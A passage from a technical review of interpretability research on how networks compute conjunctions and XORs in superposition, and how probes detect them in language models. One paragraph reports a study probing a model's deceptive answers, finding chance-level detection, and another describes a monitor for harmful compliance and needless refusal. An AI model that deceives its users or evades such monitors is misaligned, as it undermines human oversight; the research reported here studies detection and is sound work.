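The same calculation explains why so few neurons are enough. The number of combinations to check grows as a power of m, but the chance of failure on each one shrinks exponentially with the number of neurons. For fixed k and ε, the width therefore only has to grow in proportion to log m. Squaring the number of features from a million to a trillion would raise the width from 300,000 to at most 600,000.

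More active features require a much wider layer. With k active features, the interference averages about kp, so p has to shrink in proportion to 1/k. The number of neurons that a pair shares, dp², then falls in proportion to 1/k², while the number of combinations to check grows. Together these make the width in this calculation grow roughly as k³ log m.

Hänni and colleagues use p = log²m/√d instead of a fixed p, which makes the error vanish as the layer grows. They get a width of order log⁸m/ε². This is polylogarithmic (a power of log m), so for large m it is far below any positive power of m. For practical sizes, though, the formula is misleading. Shi and colleagues point out that the eighth power of log₂ m is about 25 billion for a million features. An ε of 0.1 multiplies this by a hundred, which gives five times as many neurons as using one per pair. The high power comes from a loose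 proof, and the circuit itself does not need it.

The same construction works for conjunctions of n features if the bias is changed to −(n − 1) and p is increased so that n features still share neurons. Since every yes-or-no function of a few features is a weighted sum of conjunctions, such layers make all these functions readable. The interference grows with n, however.

### Inputs that are already in superposition

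Features may reach a deeper layer in superposition rather than each having its own coordinate. Hänni and colleagues adapt the construction by setting each neuron's weight vector to the sum of the representation vectors in its subset. The neuron's input is still the number of active features it reads, but with interference from all the others in the subset.

The paper's abstract states that a single layer needs on the order of m^(2/3) neurons for m features in this case, ignoring logarithmic factors, but Theorem 2 states √m. For a million features, these are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

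The larger figure comes from adding up the interference. Suppose the input has d dimensions and the layer has d neurons, and the representation vectors are random, so that any two overlap by about 1/√d. A neuron reads mp features, and each of the k active features overlaps with all of them, so the interference is about √(kmp/d). Lowering p reduces it, but if p falls much below 1/√d, many pairs of features no longer share any neurons. At p = 1/√d, the interference is √(km)/d^(3/4), which stays small only if d is well above m^(2/3).

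The proof sketch of Theorem 2 uses the same weights, and its only justification for √m is a remark that careful tracking of the errors gives this width. This can't be right for random vectors, because at d = √m the interference would be about d^(1/4), far larger than the signal. But Theorem 2 requires only that some choice of representation vectors works, and a better choice than random ones is easy to find. Each feature's vector can have a 1 for every neuron that should read the feature and a 0 for every other neuron. The sum of the active features' vectors then already contains the number each neuron needs, so neuron i only has to compute ReLU(xᵢ − 1). In the example above, this stores a million features in 300,000 dimensions, and every conjunction is as readable as before. For large m, the required width is again of order log m, so √m is more than enough. The exponent of 2/3 therefore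 comes from combining this particular readout with vectors unrelated to the neurons' subsets.

The same exponent applies when layers are stacked. Theorem 8 of Hänni and colleagues requires a width of order m^(2/3)k² for networks that emulate a logical circuit with m features at every step. Shi and colleagues accordingly list √m as the width for a single layer and m^(2/3) as the width for deep circuits. In a deep circuit, errors carry over from each layer to the next, so Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after every AND layer. It reads each feature and writes it, with random signs, to about √(d/k) neurons. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number, using a staircase function built from ReLUs, which removes any error below 1/3. A neuron in this layer again sums about m/√d features, each with an error of about 1/√d, and rounding works only while the summed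 error stays small. This limits m to about d^(3/2), as in the single layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* also attributes the d^(3/2) limit to this alternation of AND and correction layers. The guarantee is weaker than for one layer with a fixed k, because it excludes a negligible fraction of the inputs.

A network that needs only some of the conjunctions can use fewer connections. *Toward A Mathematical Framework* assigns a small random set of neurons to each wanted pair and connects each feature only to the neurons assigned to pairs that include it. The paper estimates that a layer can then compute up to about d² chosen conjunctions, even if the number of stored features is far greater than any fixed power of d.

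Universal-AND does not contradict the lower bound proved by Adler and Shavit (2024). *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* shows that computing m′ features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, which is more than m neurons if m′ is the number of all pairs. But the bound applies to an architecture that can compute any chosen list of conjunctions in any order, and whose parameters must specify that list. Universal-AND is one fixed function, and the free readout weights determine which answer belongs to which pair. Adler and Shavit also note that a model can use fewer neurons than their bound requires if only its neurons are in superposition and each input and output is represented separately.

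### The circuit that training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on Universal-AND, with one input coordinate per feature. The standard setting had 100 features, with exactly three active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. A trained linear readout output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. With three active features, 4,656 of the pairs have neither feature active and only three have both, so a network that always output 0 would have a mean squared error of 0.0006. Newgas therefore grouped the pairs by whether they had zero, one or two active features, and gave each group equal total weight in the loss.

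Each neuron's trained weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, assigned to features in no discernible pattern. Typical values were u = 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and l = −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron therefore responds to every feature and contributes to the readout of every pair, whereas a neuron in the subset construction ignores most features. Training produced the same design at nearly every width Newgas tried. It did not produce the error-free solution of one neuron per pair, even when the network had enough neurons for it.

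We can see how the circuit computes the AND of two features by grouping the neurons by their weights on those features. Class A neurons have the positive weight for both features, B1 only for the first, B2 only for the second, and C for neither. When three quarters of the weights are positive, these classes make up about 56, 19, 19 and 6 percent of the neurons. The following table gives the output of a neuron in each class, with a bias of 0.05 and no other feature active.

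| Active in the pair | Class A | Class B1 | Class B2 | Class C | Readout: four times (A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both features | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| only feature 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only feature 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| neither feature | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The readout averages the neurons within each class, adds the averages for A and C, subtracts those for B1 and B2, and multiplies the result by 4. Neurons whose two weights agree therefore get a positive sign, and neurons whose weights differ get a negative one. When both features are active, a class A neuron outputs 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. A B1 or B2 neuron receives 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.10 and a class C neuron receives −0.45, so the ReLU sets all three to 0, and the readout is 4 × 0.25 = 1. When only feature 1 is active, A and B1 neurons both output 0.15 and B2 and C neurons output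 0, so the readout is 0.

This pattern of signs picks out products. If the neurons squared their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and the weights were +1 and −1, the same combination would be

(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

and for features with values 0 and 1, the product x₁x₂ is the AND. The ReLU is not a square, but it bends, and that is enough to leave a similar term behind. Other combinations of the four averages give OR or XOR, and a similar readout even works with random, untrained hidden weights.

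The cancellation also holds under interference from other active features. If feature 2 is absent, its weight has no effect, so A and B1 neurons receive inputs with the same distribution, as do B2 and C neurons. The readout therefore averages zero unless both features are present. When a third feature is active alongside the pair, three quarters of the class A neurons output 0.35 and the rest output 0, while the other classes stay at 0. The class A average is then 0.2625, which gives a readout of 1.05. In the subset construction, by contrast, interference is never negative and shifts the average.

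### When each circuit has the smaller error

What remains in the trained circuit is random variation, because each class contains a limited number of neurons. Newgas compares the variance of the two circuits, assuming that the ReLU multiplies the variance of a neuron's input by a constant β. In the subset circuit, the interference at one neuron has variance kp(1 − p), and the readout averages about dp² neurons, so the readout has variance

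βk(1 − p)/(dp)

In the two-valued circuit, let q be the share of positive weights. The interference at one neuron has variance (u − l)²kq(1 − q). More active features also make the four classes respond more alike, and Newgas estimates that the readout weights must grow as √k to compensate. Adding up the four classes gives

16β(u − l)²k²/(q(1 − q)d)

With p = log²m/√d, the variance is of order k/(√d log²m) for the subset circuit and k²/d for the two-valued circuit. In large networks, the two-valued circuit therefore has the smaller variance if k grows more slowly than √d/log²m, and the larger if k grows faster. Each of its neurons is noisier, but the readout averages over all d neurons instead of the few that a pair shares.

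This criterion doesn't explain the result at the size Newgas trained. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is about 1.5, and k was 3, so the criterion favors the subset circuit. But the formula for p gives 0.67 at this size, which is hardly sparse, and the comparison ignores the constants and the upward shift in the subset circuit's average. Calculating the errors directly is more informative, so the next table gives the root-mean-square error of each readout, using p = 0.1 for the subset circuit and the typical weights above for the other.

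| Active in the pair | Subset circuit | Two-valued circuit |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| one | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| neither | 0.06 | 0.12 |

If the three cases count equally, as they did in training, the overall error is 0.16 for the subset circuit and 0.08 for the two-valued one. Other values of p lower the subset circuit's error only slightly. The subset circuit is better where neither feature is active, so the choice of loss probably influenced which circuit training found. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas used, also favors the two-valued circuit, because it penalizes many small weights less than a few large ones.

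Training did not switch to the subset circuit when more features were active. With about ten or more of the 100 features active, and especially with no more neurons than features, some networks output roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which involves no conjunction. Among multiples of x₁ + x₂, this one has the smallest squared error when pairs with one active feature and pairs with two count equally. Other networks kept their hidden weights near their random starting values and relied on the readout.

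Training on a related task does produce sparse circuits. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 numerical features, with two nonzero on average. When trained with the usual squared error, the network computed half the outputs perfectly and did not compute the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature had large positive weights to five to seven neurons and small negative weights to the others, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve outputs.

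To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons. In every case, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature. They also replaced the learned subsets of neurons with subsets designed to overlap little, using three adjustable numbers for all the weights, and the loss rose by only about 12 percent. These subsets closely resemble those of Hänni and colleagues. Hänni and colleagues also require every single error to be small, which is closer to penalizing the fourth power of the error than its square. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network computes a ReLU for each feature rather than conjunctions, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the loss would have led Newgas's networks to a sparse circuit.

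### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists had already noticed that neurons responding to combinations of variables make more functions linearly readable. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analyzed prefrontal cortex recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, they coined the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons that encode several task variables at once. The mixing can be linear, where a neuron's response is a weighted sum of the variables, or nonlinear, where the effect of one variable depends on another.

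Suppose a task has two colors and two shapes, which makes four conditions. If every neuron responds to color, to shape or to a weighted sum of the two, the population's responses to the four conditions lie at the corners of a parallelogram, however many neurons there are. A linear classifier can then produce 14 of the 16 possible labelings of the conditions, all except XOR and its opposite. Adding a neuron that responds to only one combination moves one corner out of the plane, which makes all 16 labelings possible. The number of dimensions the responses span therefore limits what a linear readout can do. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with this dimensionality.

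Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the recorded responses. Shi and colleagues report that this dimensionality reached the maximum possible for the task's conditions after Rigotti's team enlarged the population by resampling. In a simulated population with the same noise, where each neuron responded to only one variable, the dimensionality stayed below the maximum.

However, the brain does not necessarily keep every combination readable. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from 376 neurons in two macaques, starting with their first session on a task in which the XOR of a color and a shape predicted a reward. The dimensionality of the neural activity fell as the animals learned.

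## What have probes for conjunctions and XORs found in language models?

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that a language model that linearly represents two features may well represent their XOR too, even if it has no obvious use for it. In January 2024 Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, set out to refute this. He found it hard to believe, partly because such extra directions should make probes fail on new kinds of input far more often than they do. However, his experiments supported Shah's claim.

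When probes are judged by accuracy, XOR is a better test than AND of whether a model represents the combination of two features. If the model stores the features only as a sum, a linear probe can be perfect on their AND but can reach at most 75 percent accuracy on their XOR, assuming all four combinations of values are equally common. An accurate XOR probe therefore requires some component of the activations that depends on their combination, although that component may belong to a third feature that coincides with the XOR in the data.

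### The Alice and Bob experiment

Marks started with about 1,500 statements of the form "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and the same number with "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each statement and its negation the same speaker. This makes eight kinds of input:

| Speaker | The city of … | Alice | Not | True | Alice XOR not | Not XOR true |
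|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Kaifeng is in Mexico | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | Calgary is in Canada | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | Chicago is not in the United States | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | Shanghai is not in Mexico | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | Bangkok is in Thailand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | Turin is not in Italy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
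| Alice | Oslo is not in Venezuela | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

He ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, recorded the 5,120 activations at layer 14 for the period ending each statement, and fitted logistic regression probes to 80 percent of the data. The probes for XORs classified the remaining 20 percent perfectly or almost perfectly.

The important column is "Alice XOR not". Marks chose this pair because nobody has suggested a natural meaning for its XOR. "Not XOR true" does have a natural meaning that would be useful for a model to compute, since it equals 1 exactly when the statement names the right country, with or without a "not".

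With 5,120 weights and about 2,400 training examples, a probe can fit almost any training labels, so only its held-out accuracy is informative. The train-test split was also flawed, because a statement was often in the training set while its negation was in the test set. For "Alice XOR not", a statement and its negation always have opposite labels, so a probe that had memorized cities would do worse than chance, and this kind of memorization can't explain the near-perfect score. For "not XOR true", they have the same label, so memorization would help, which makes that result less reliable.

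In a second version, Marks centered the negated and non-negated statements separately by subtracting each group's average from its members. A linear probe can then no longer detect whether a statement contains "not", but the probes for "Alice XOR not" and "not XOR true" still worked. This test is harder than the first because, if the representation were a plain sum of contributions from the speaker and "not", centering would leave only the speaker's. "Alice XOR not" agrees with the speaker in one group and disagrees in the other, so no linear probe for it could then beat 50 percent.

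The XOR had low salience, though. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" lay roughly along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward.

Marks also tried putting the speaker's name at the end of the statement, and using random generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". He found near-perfect XOR probes in every case.

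To test whether any large network would do the same, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, permuting each parameter along its last dimension. This preserves many of the weights' statistics but destroys what the model learned in training. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because a word's embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75 percent accuracy.

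This control shows that training matters, but it doesn't rule out a readable XOR in a random network. Fabien Roger, replying to Marks, passed vectors of random +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialized ReLU blocks. A probe could read the XOR of two entries when the input contained many copies of each entry, but not when it contained only one. Newgas's toy networks also allow readouts of pairs from a random hidden layer. The shuffled model may have contained an XOR signal too weak for a probe to find with 2,400 examples.

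There is little independent confirmation of Marks's results. One reader tried a similar experiment with Amazon product reviews and an undisclosed in-house model. Probes for the speaker and for the review's sentiment scored above 90 percent, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75 percent at any layer, as one would expect if the model stored the two features and never combined them. The reader had low confidence in the result and said the setting was not exactly comparable. No one appears to have published a replication on a newer model with a pair as arbitrary as "Alice" and "not", so the general claim rests on a few pairs of features in one family of models from 2023.

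### Why would a model represent an XOR it doesn't need?

A small departure from a plain sum is enough to make an XOR readable. Let a and b be 1 when features A and B are present and 0 otherwise, and suppose the activations are

x = a·v_A + b·v_B + ab·δu

where v_A, v_B and u are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The last term, of size δ, appears only when both features are present. Then

v_A·x + v_B·x − (2/δ)(u·x) = a + b − 2ab

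which is exactly the XOR. The catch is the factor 2/δ. If δ is 0.1, this readout magnifies any noise along u twentyfold, so it works only if little else varies in that direction. Marks's sentences all follow one template and leave little else to vary, whereas product reviews differ in countless ways. That might be why the attempt with reviews failed, even if the model did contain a term of this kind.

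The explanations differ about where the extra term comes from. The simplest is that it arises by chance, because after many layers of nonlinear functions in a high-dimensional space, some direction may happen to separate the XOR. Marks rejected this explanation because the shuffled network should then have done as well as the trained one, and it didn't. Roger's experiment is compatible with a weaker version of the explanation, since language models often store features redundantly, though perhaps not redundantly enough for it to hold.

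A commenter, Hoagy, proposed that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, each divide a fixed total of attention. A head that fetches information about both A and B gives less weight to A when B is also present, which changes A's contribution to the activations. Something similar could happen in neurons that respond to both features. If so, XORs should be weak, and they should get stronger as a model fits more computation into the same layers. They should also appear in a small network trained on a task where they are useless.

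Newgas's networks come close to that last test. Training rewarded them only for computing ANDs, yet the same neurons support a readout of XOR. With the typical weights and the four classes of neurons described earlier, the readouts are

feature 1 = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

feature 1 XOR feature 2 = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

where each letter stands for the average output of a class. (Newgas prints the first formula with B1 and B2 exchanged.) Spread over the individual neurons, the weight vector for XOR is about 3.5 times as long as the one for the single feature, mainly because class C has so few neurons. It magnifies noise by the same factor, and a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to prefer the single feature. The networks are not a clean test of Hoagy's idea, however, because computing an AND already requires a term that depends on both features.

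Some conjunctions are useful for a model to compute, such as "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan", which together identify a person. For an arbitrary pair, Marks gave the most weight to the possibility that the model contains many features that each correlate slightly with A AND B, beyond their correlation with A or B alone, and that a probe pools these signals. If so, XORs should be faint and should disappear when shuffling destroys the model's real features, and Marks observed both. But near-perfect probe accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little noise, and he found both surprising for a pair like "Alice" and "not".

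Shah's explanation was that XORs are useful. If a model has separate directions for A, B and their XOR, a later layer can compute any of the 16 yes-or-no functions of A and B as a weighted sum. The sum's three weights and constant are four adjustable numbers, enough to match the four values of any such function. Gwern, another commenter, added that early layers lack the information to determine which combinations later layers will use, so a model might compute many in advance and discard most. If so, the useless XORs should be rarer in models trained to be sparse, and deleting them should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

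Marks objected that no model needs to represent whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" is present. Shah replied that XORs can appear for more than one reason. The model computes some because they help it predict text, and these should be strong. Others are by-products, which should be weak and get weaker as more features are combined. This weakening matters because N features have about 2^N XORs of all sizes, far more than a model could keep in separate directions.

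No experiment has settled the question for arbitrary pairs. But if the mixed account is right, XORs with a meaning should be much more salient than the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which researchers can test.

### Truth combined with negation

"Not XOR true" is such a case. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, arrived at this feature while trying to explain why probes for truth fail on negated sentences. They collected affirmative and negated statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then approximated the activations of LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, over the final period, as

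x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average for statements of that topic and sentence type, so subtracting it amounts to Marks's centering. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones.

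The product τp is an XOR in different notation. It is +1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, that is, whenever the claim without any "not" is correct.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, computes the two directions by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true statements, once for affirmative sentences and once for negated ones. The sum of the two differences points along t_G, and the affirmative difference minus the negated one points along t_P. If a model stored truth and negation as a plain sum, the two differences would be equal and t_P would be zero.

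LLaMA3-8B has a direction for the XOR of truth and negation. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations within each topic to isolate the variation related to truth, and the first two principal components accounted for more than 60 percent of it. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G, the general truth direction, and the second had a similarity of 0.93 with t_P, the truth direction that reverses for negated statements. On topics left out of the fitting, t_P classified affirmative statements accurately and got nearly every negated one wrong, as a direction for this XOR should. Memorized cities can't explain the result, because the test topics were new. The same two directions appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

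This XOR is therefore one of the strongest signals related to truth, as the mixed account predicts. But the comparison with Marks's components is loose, because Bürger and colleagues first removed the variation unrelated to truth.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) repeated the analysis for the city statements with a Llama-2 model and a different method. It found three perpendicular directions, one for whether the statement is true, one for whether the claim without "not" is correct, and one for whether "not" is present. Shah described this arrangement, in which two features and their XOR each have a separate direction.

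The balance between the directions changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7 the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used, both were about 0.33. In later layers t_G became dominant and t_P's share shrank. Accordingly, a probe trained on affirmative city statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, but one trained at the middle layers worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing.

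They also suggest that the early probes pick up surface features such as polarity. But t_P distinguishes "Calgary is in Canada" from "Calgary is in Mexico", which have the same polarity, so polarity isn't quite what it measures. The figures fit a more specific account, in which the model first computes whether the city and country match, then combines this with the presence or absence of "not" to determine whether the statement is true. On this account, truth is the XOR of match and "not". Match could also be described as the XOR of truth and "not", since each of the three is determined by the XOR of the other two. The order in which they appear across layers favors treating truth as the XOR, but this is indirect evidence about how the model computes them.

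Other results show limits to what the subspace can do. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false numerical comparisons, such as "fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate only along t_G. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that whether a truth probe carries over to negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used a probe restricted to a truth-and-polarity plane to detect deceptive answers from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Its AUC averaged 0.48 over four datasets and two layers, and ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.47, both at chance. Detecting a lie is a different task from telling true sentences from false ones, so this result is evidence against using the subspace to detect lies, not against its existence.

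These studies also tested literal conjunctions, of the form "It is the case both that … and that …". Poulis and colleagues found that probes for the truth of two joined city statements became almost perfectly accurate in early to middle layers, about as early as probes for single facts. A probe could reach the same accuracy if the model stored only whether each claim was true, so this result doesn't show that the model had evaluated the conjunction by those layers.

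### Two-word phrases

The activations themselves give better evidence for conjunctions than a probe's accuracy does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined 21 compound words whose parts mean something quite different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A language model receives each compound as two tokens, so to recognize "social security" it has to detect that the current token is "security" and the previous one was "social".

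Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which can give a nonzero weight to only a few neurons, to detect two-word phrases in the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). They took the activations directly after the nonlinear function in each layer. The negative examples contained one word of the phrase paired with a different word. For each phrase, they found many single neurons that separated it from these examples almost perfectly.

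The neurons were far less specific on a wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the inputs that activated it most strongly, and 16 of the top 20 were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A neuron that a probe selects for one phrase can therefore respond mostly to other phrases.

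Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Three neurons in the same layer responded to "social security" and mostly stayed inactive when only one of the two words was present. Each also responded to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but they shared few of these. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The subset construction of Hänni and colleagues works on the same principle. It suits phrases especially well because only one two-word phrase can end at any token, so the conjunctions rarely interfere with one another.

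A probe's accuracy alone would not prove that the neurons compute a conjunction. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three separate neurons for living, female and soccer. A probe on one of these neurons would then do badly, but a probe on all three would do well even though none of them combines the features. For "social security", however, each neuron responds much more to the phrase than to either word without the other. If a neuron barely activates for "social" alone or "security" alone but is active for both together, its output isn't a sum of two separate contributions.

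Gurnee and colleagues found large input weights combined with large negative biases mostly in the early layers. A conjunction detector needs this combination, and the early layers are where a model would have to assemble words and phrases from tokens. The finding also supports their account of what early layers do, although they tested only a small number of phrases directly.

### Who saw whom, and which disc is where

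"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words. If a model's activations were a sum of one vector per word, the two sentences would produce identical activations. To tell them apart, the model needs features such as "the subject is the actor", which combines a word with its role in the sentence.

Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, build such features systematically. Every role has a vector r and every filler, here a word, has a vector f. The pair is represented by the outer product f rᵀ, a grid that contains each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r, and the grids for all the pairs in a sentence add up. If actor and subject are both (1, 0), and chef and object are both (0, 1), the four cells of the grid contain:

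| Sentence | Actor, subject | Actor, object | Chef, subject | Chef, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The chef will see the actor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One can find the subject by multiplying the grid by a vector whose inner product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with every other role vector. Such a vector exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, and the product is the filler's vector. Each entry of the product is a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe can compute it.

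Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether language models store sentences in this way. They used sentences of the form above, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and fitted a linear transformation of a tensor product representation to the activations at each sentence's final period. The fit explained more than 60 percent of the variance in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and more than 90 percent in three sentence-embedding models.

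From each fit, Zhang and McCoy derived probes for the subject, verb and object without training them on labels. These probes all use the same word vectors and differ only in the role they extract, yet they largely matched the accuracy of trained probes. This suggests that the model represents "chef" in related ways whether the chef sees or is seen. In an exploratory test, the fit also extended to combinations of word and role left out of the training data.

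The formula contains a term for "the subject is the actor" and another for "the object is the chef", but none for the two together. It is a plain sum of features, each of which is a word-role pair. If activations followed the formula exactly, a linear probe could classify the AND of two such pairs, but not their XOR. Any combinations of pairs would have to be in the variance that the fit leaves unexplained, which could be up to 40 percent in the language models.

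The Othello model mentioned earlier is a similar case, with 64 squares as roles and three states (mine, yours and empty) as fillers. Ordinary probes for it use 192 separate weight vectors, one for each combination of square and state. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces these with a probe that learns one vector per square, one per state and a linear map from the activations to a grid of numbers. The probe's score for square s and state c is r_sᵀB f_c, where r_s is the square's vector, f_c is the state's vector and B is the grid. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes, and both reached 99 percent accuracy. When the ordinary probes were compressed to the same number of parameters by a generic method, they reached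 only 85 percent.

A tensor product probe can succeed on activations that contain no shared vectors for squares or colors. Lee and colleagues also fitted their probe to synthetic activations in which every combination of square and state had its own random vector, and it again reached 99 percent accuracy. The probe's accuracy on the model therefore doesn't show that the model itself builds its representation of the board from squares and colors.

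The learned square vectors are more informative. About 60 percent of each square's nearest neighbors by vector were also its neighbors on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54 percent of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24 percent for the synthetic activations. The probe and the game's statistics alone therefore don't account for how strongly the model's activations reflect the board's layout. Lee and colleagues also edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board almost without error. But edits along the ordinary probe vectors worked about as well, so this experiment isn't evidence for the tensor product over 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model computes tensor products.

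## When does the readout, rather than the network, do the computing?

A probe may detect a conjunction accurately because the network combined the two features or because the probe combined them itself. The probe's ability to do this depends on the functions it can form, the number of weights it has per training example, and the nonlinear layer it reads from, which can supply useful nonlinear functions of the features even if that layer has learned nothing. Any of these can produce a false positive, in which the probe succeeds although the network never learned to combine the features. Testing on new inputs exposes only the false positives caused by too many weights.

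### Probes that multiply

Suppose the activations are a plain sum of representation vectors, and linear readouts r_A and r_B return features A and B almost exactly. No linear readout can then return A AND B with an error below 1/4. A probe with one hidden ReLU neuron can, by computing ReLU(r_A + r_B − 1), as a neuron in the network's next layer could. A probe that multiplies two linear readouts also works, since r_A · r_B is about 1 when both features are present and about 0 otherwise. If each readout is off by at most ε, the product is off by at most 2ε + ε². A probe can even compute XOR, which no linear probe can classify from such a sum, by squaring the linear readout r_A − r_B.

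In all these cases the network only stores the two features, and the probe combines them. The probe's success shows that A and B can be read out, which a separate linear probe for each would already have shown.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes to compute whether a subject and a verb from different sentences agree in number. The network could not have computed this, because it had never processed the two words together. They used small Pythia models and English sentences annotated for grammar. A subject and a verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, which is the negation of XOR. Lee and Kondor first trained 30 linear probes on single words and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair. They then trained classifiers to predict agreement from these scores.

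With the 410-million-parameter model, a linear classifier on the scores reached an AUC of 0.755. It may have beaten 0.5 because singular and plural words were not equally common. A second classifier, with one product of two weighted sums, reached 0.955. Nothing in the model had compared the two words, so the second classifier must have compared them.

A full quadratic classifier is more flexible than the single product but did worse on new pairs. It has a separate weight for every product of two scores, 1,891 in all, compared with about 180 for the single product and its linear terms. Its AUC was at least 0.995 on the training pairs but only 0.872 on new pairs. The single product could express the rule and had few enough weights to learn it from the available data.

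Whether the network or the probe does the computing matters only for claims about what the network computes. A monitor's user just needs the right answer, so the monitor can do some of the computing itself. Lee and Kondor also built a monitor for two kinds of mistake, complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. Whether a response is a mistake again depends on an XOR-like combination, here of the request's riskiness and the model's refusal. The classifier with a product term had an AUC of 0.976, and the linear one 0.906.

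### Which nonlinear probes are principled?

Lee and Kondor's main result concerns the choice of probe family. They start from the fact that a network's activations have no unique coordinates. We can replace the final layer's activations x with Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust the output weights so that the model's outputs stay the same. Lee and Kondor prove a converse, that if two models with linear output layers give every input the same scores, their final activations must be related in this way. The proof assumes that the activations span the whole space and that the output matrices have full rank.

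Whether a property is readable should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so Lee and Kondor require a probe family to be closed under these changes of coordinates. They also require the family to be simple, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. They prove that the polynomials up to some fixed degree are the only families that meet both requirements, apart from the family that contains only the zero function. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds all products of two activations.

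Polynomials qualify because substituting Ax + b into a polynomial doesn't raise its degree. Proving that nothing else qualifies is harder. ReLU, for example, fails because shifting ReLU(t) along the axis gives ReLU(t − c) for every number c, each with its bend in a different place, and no finite list of functions can generate them all.

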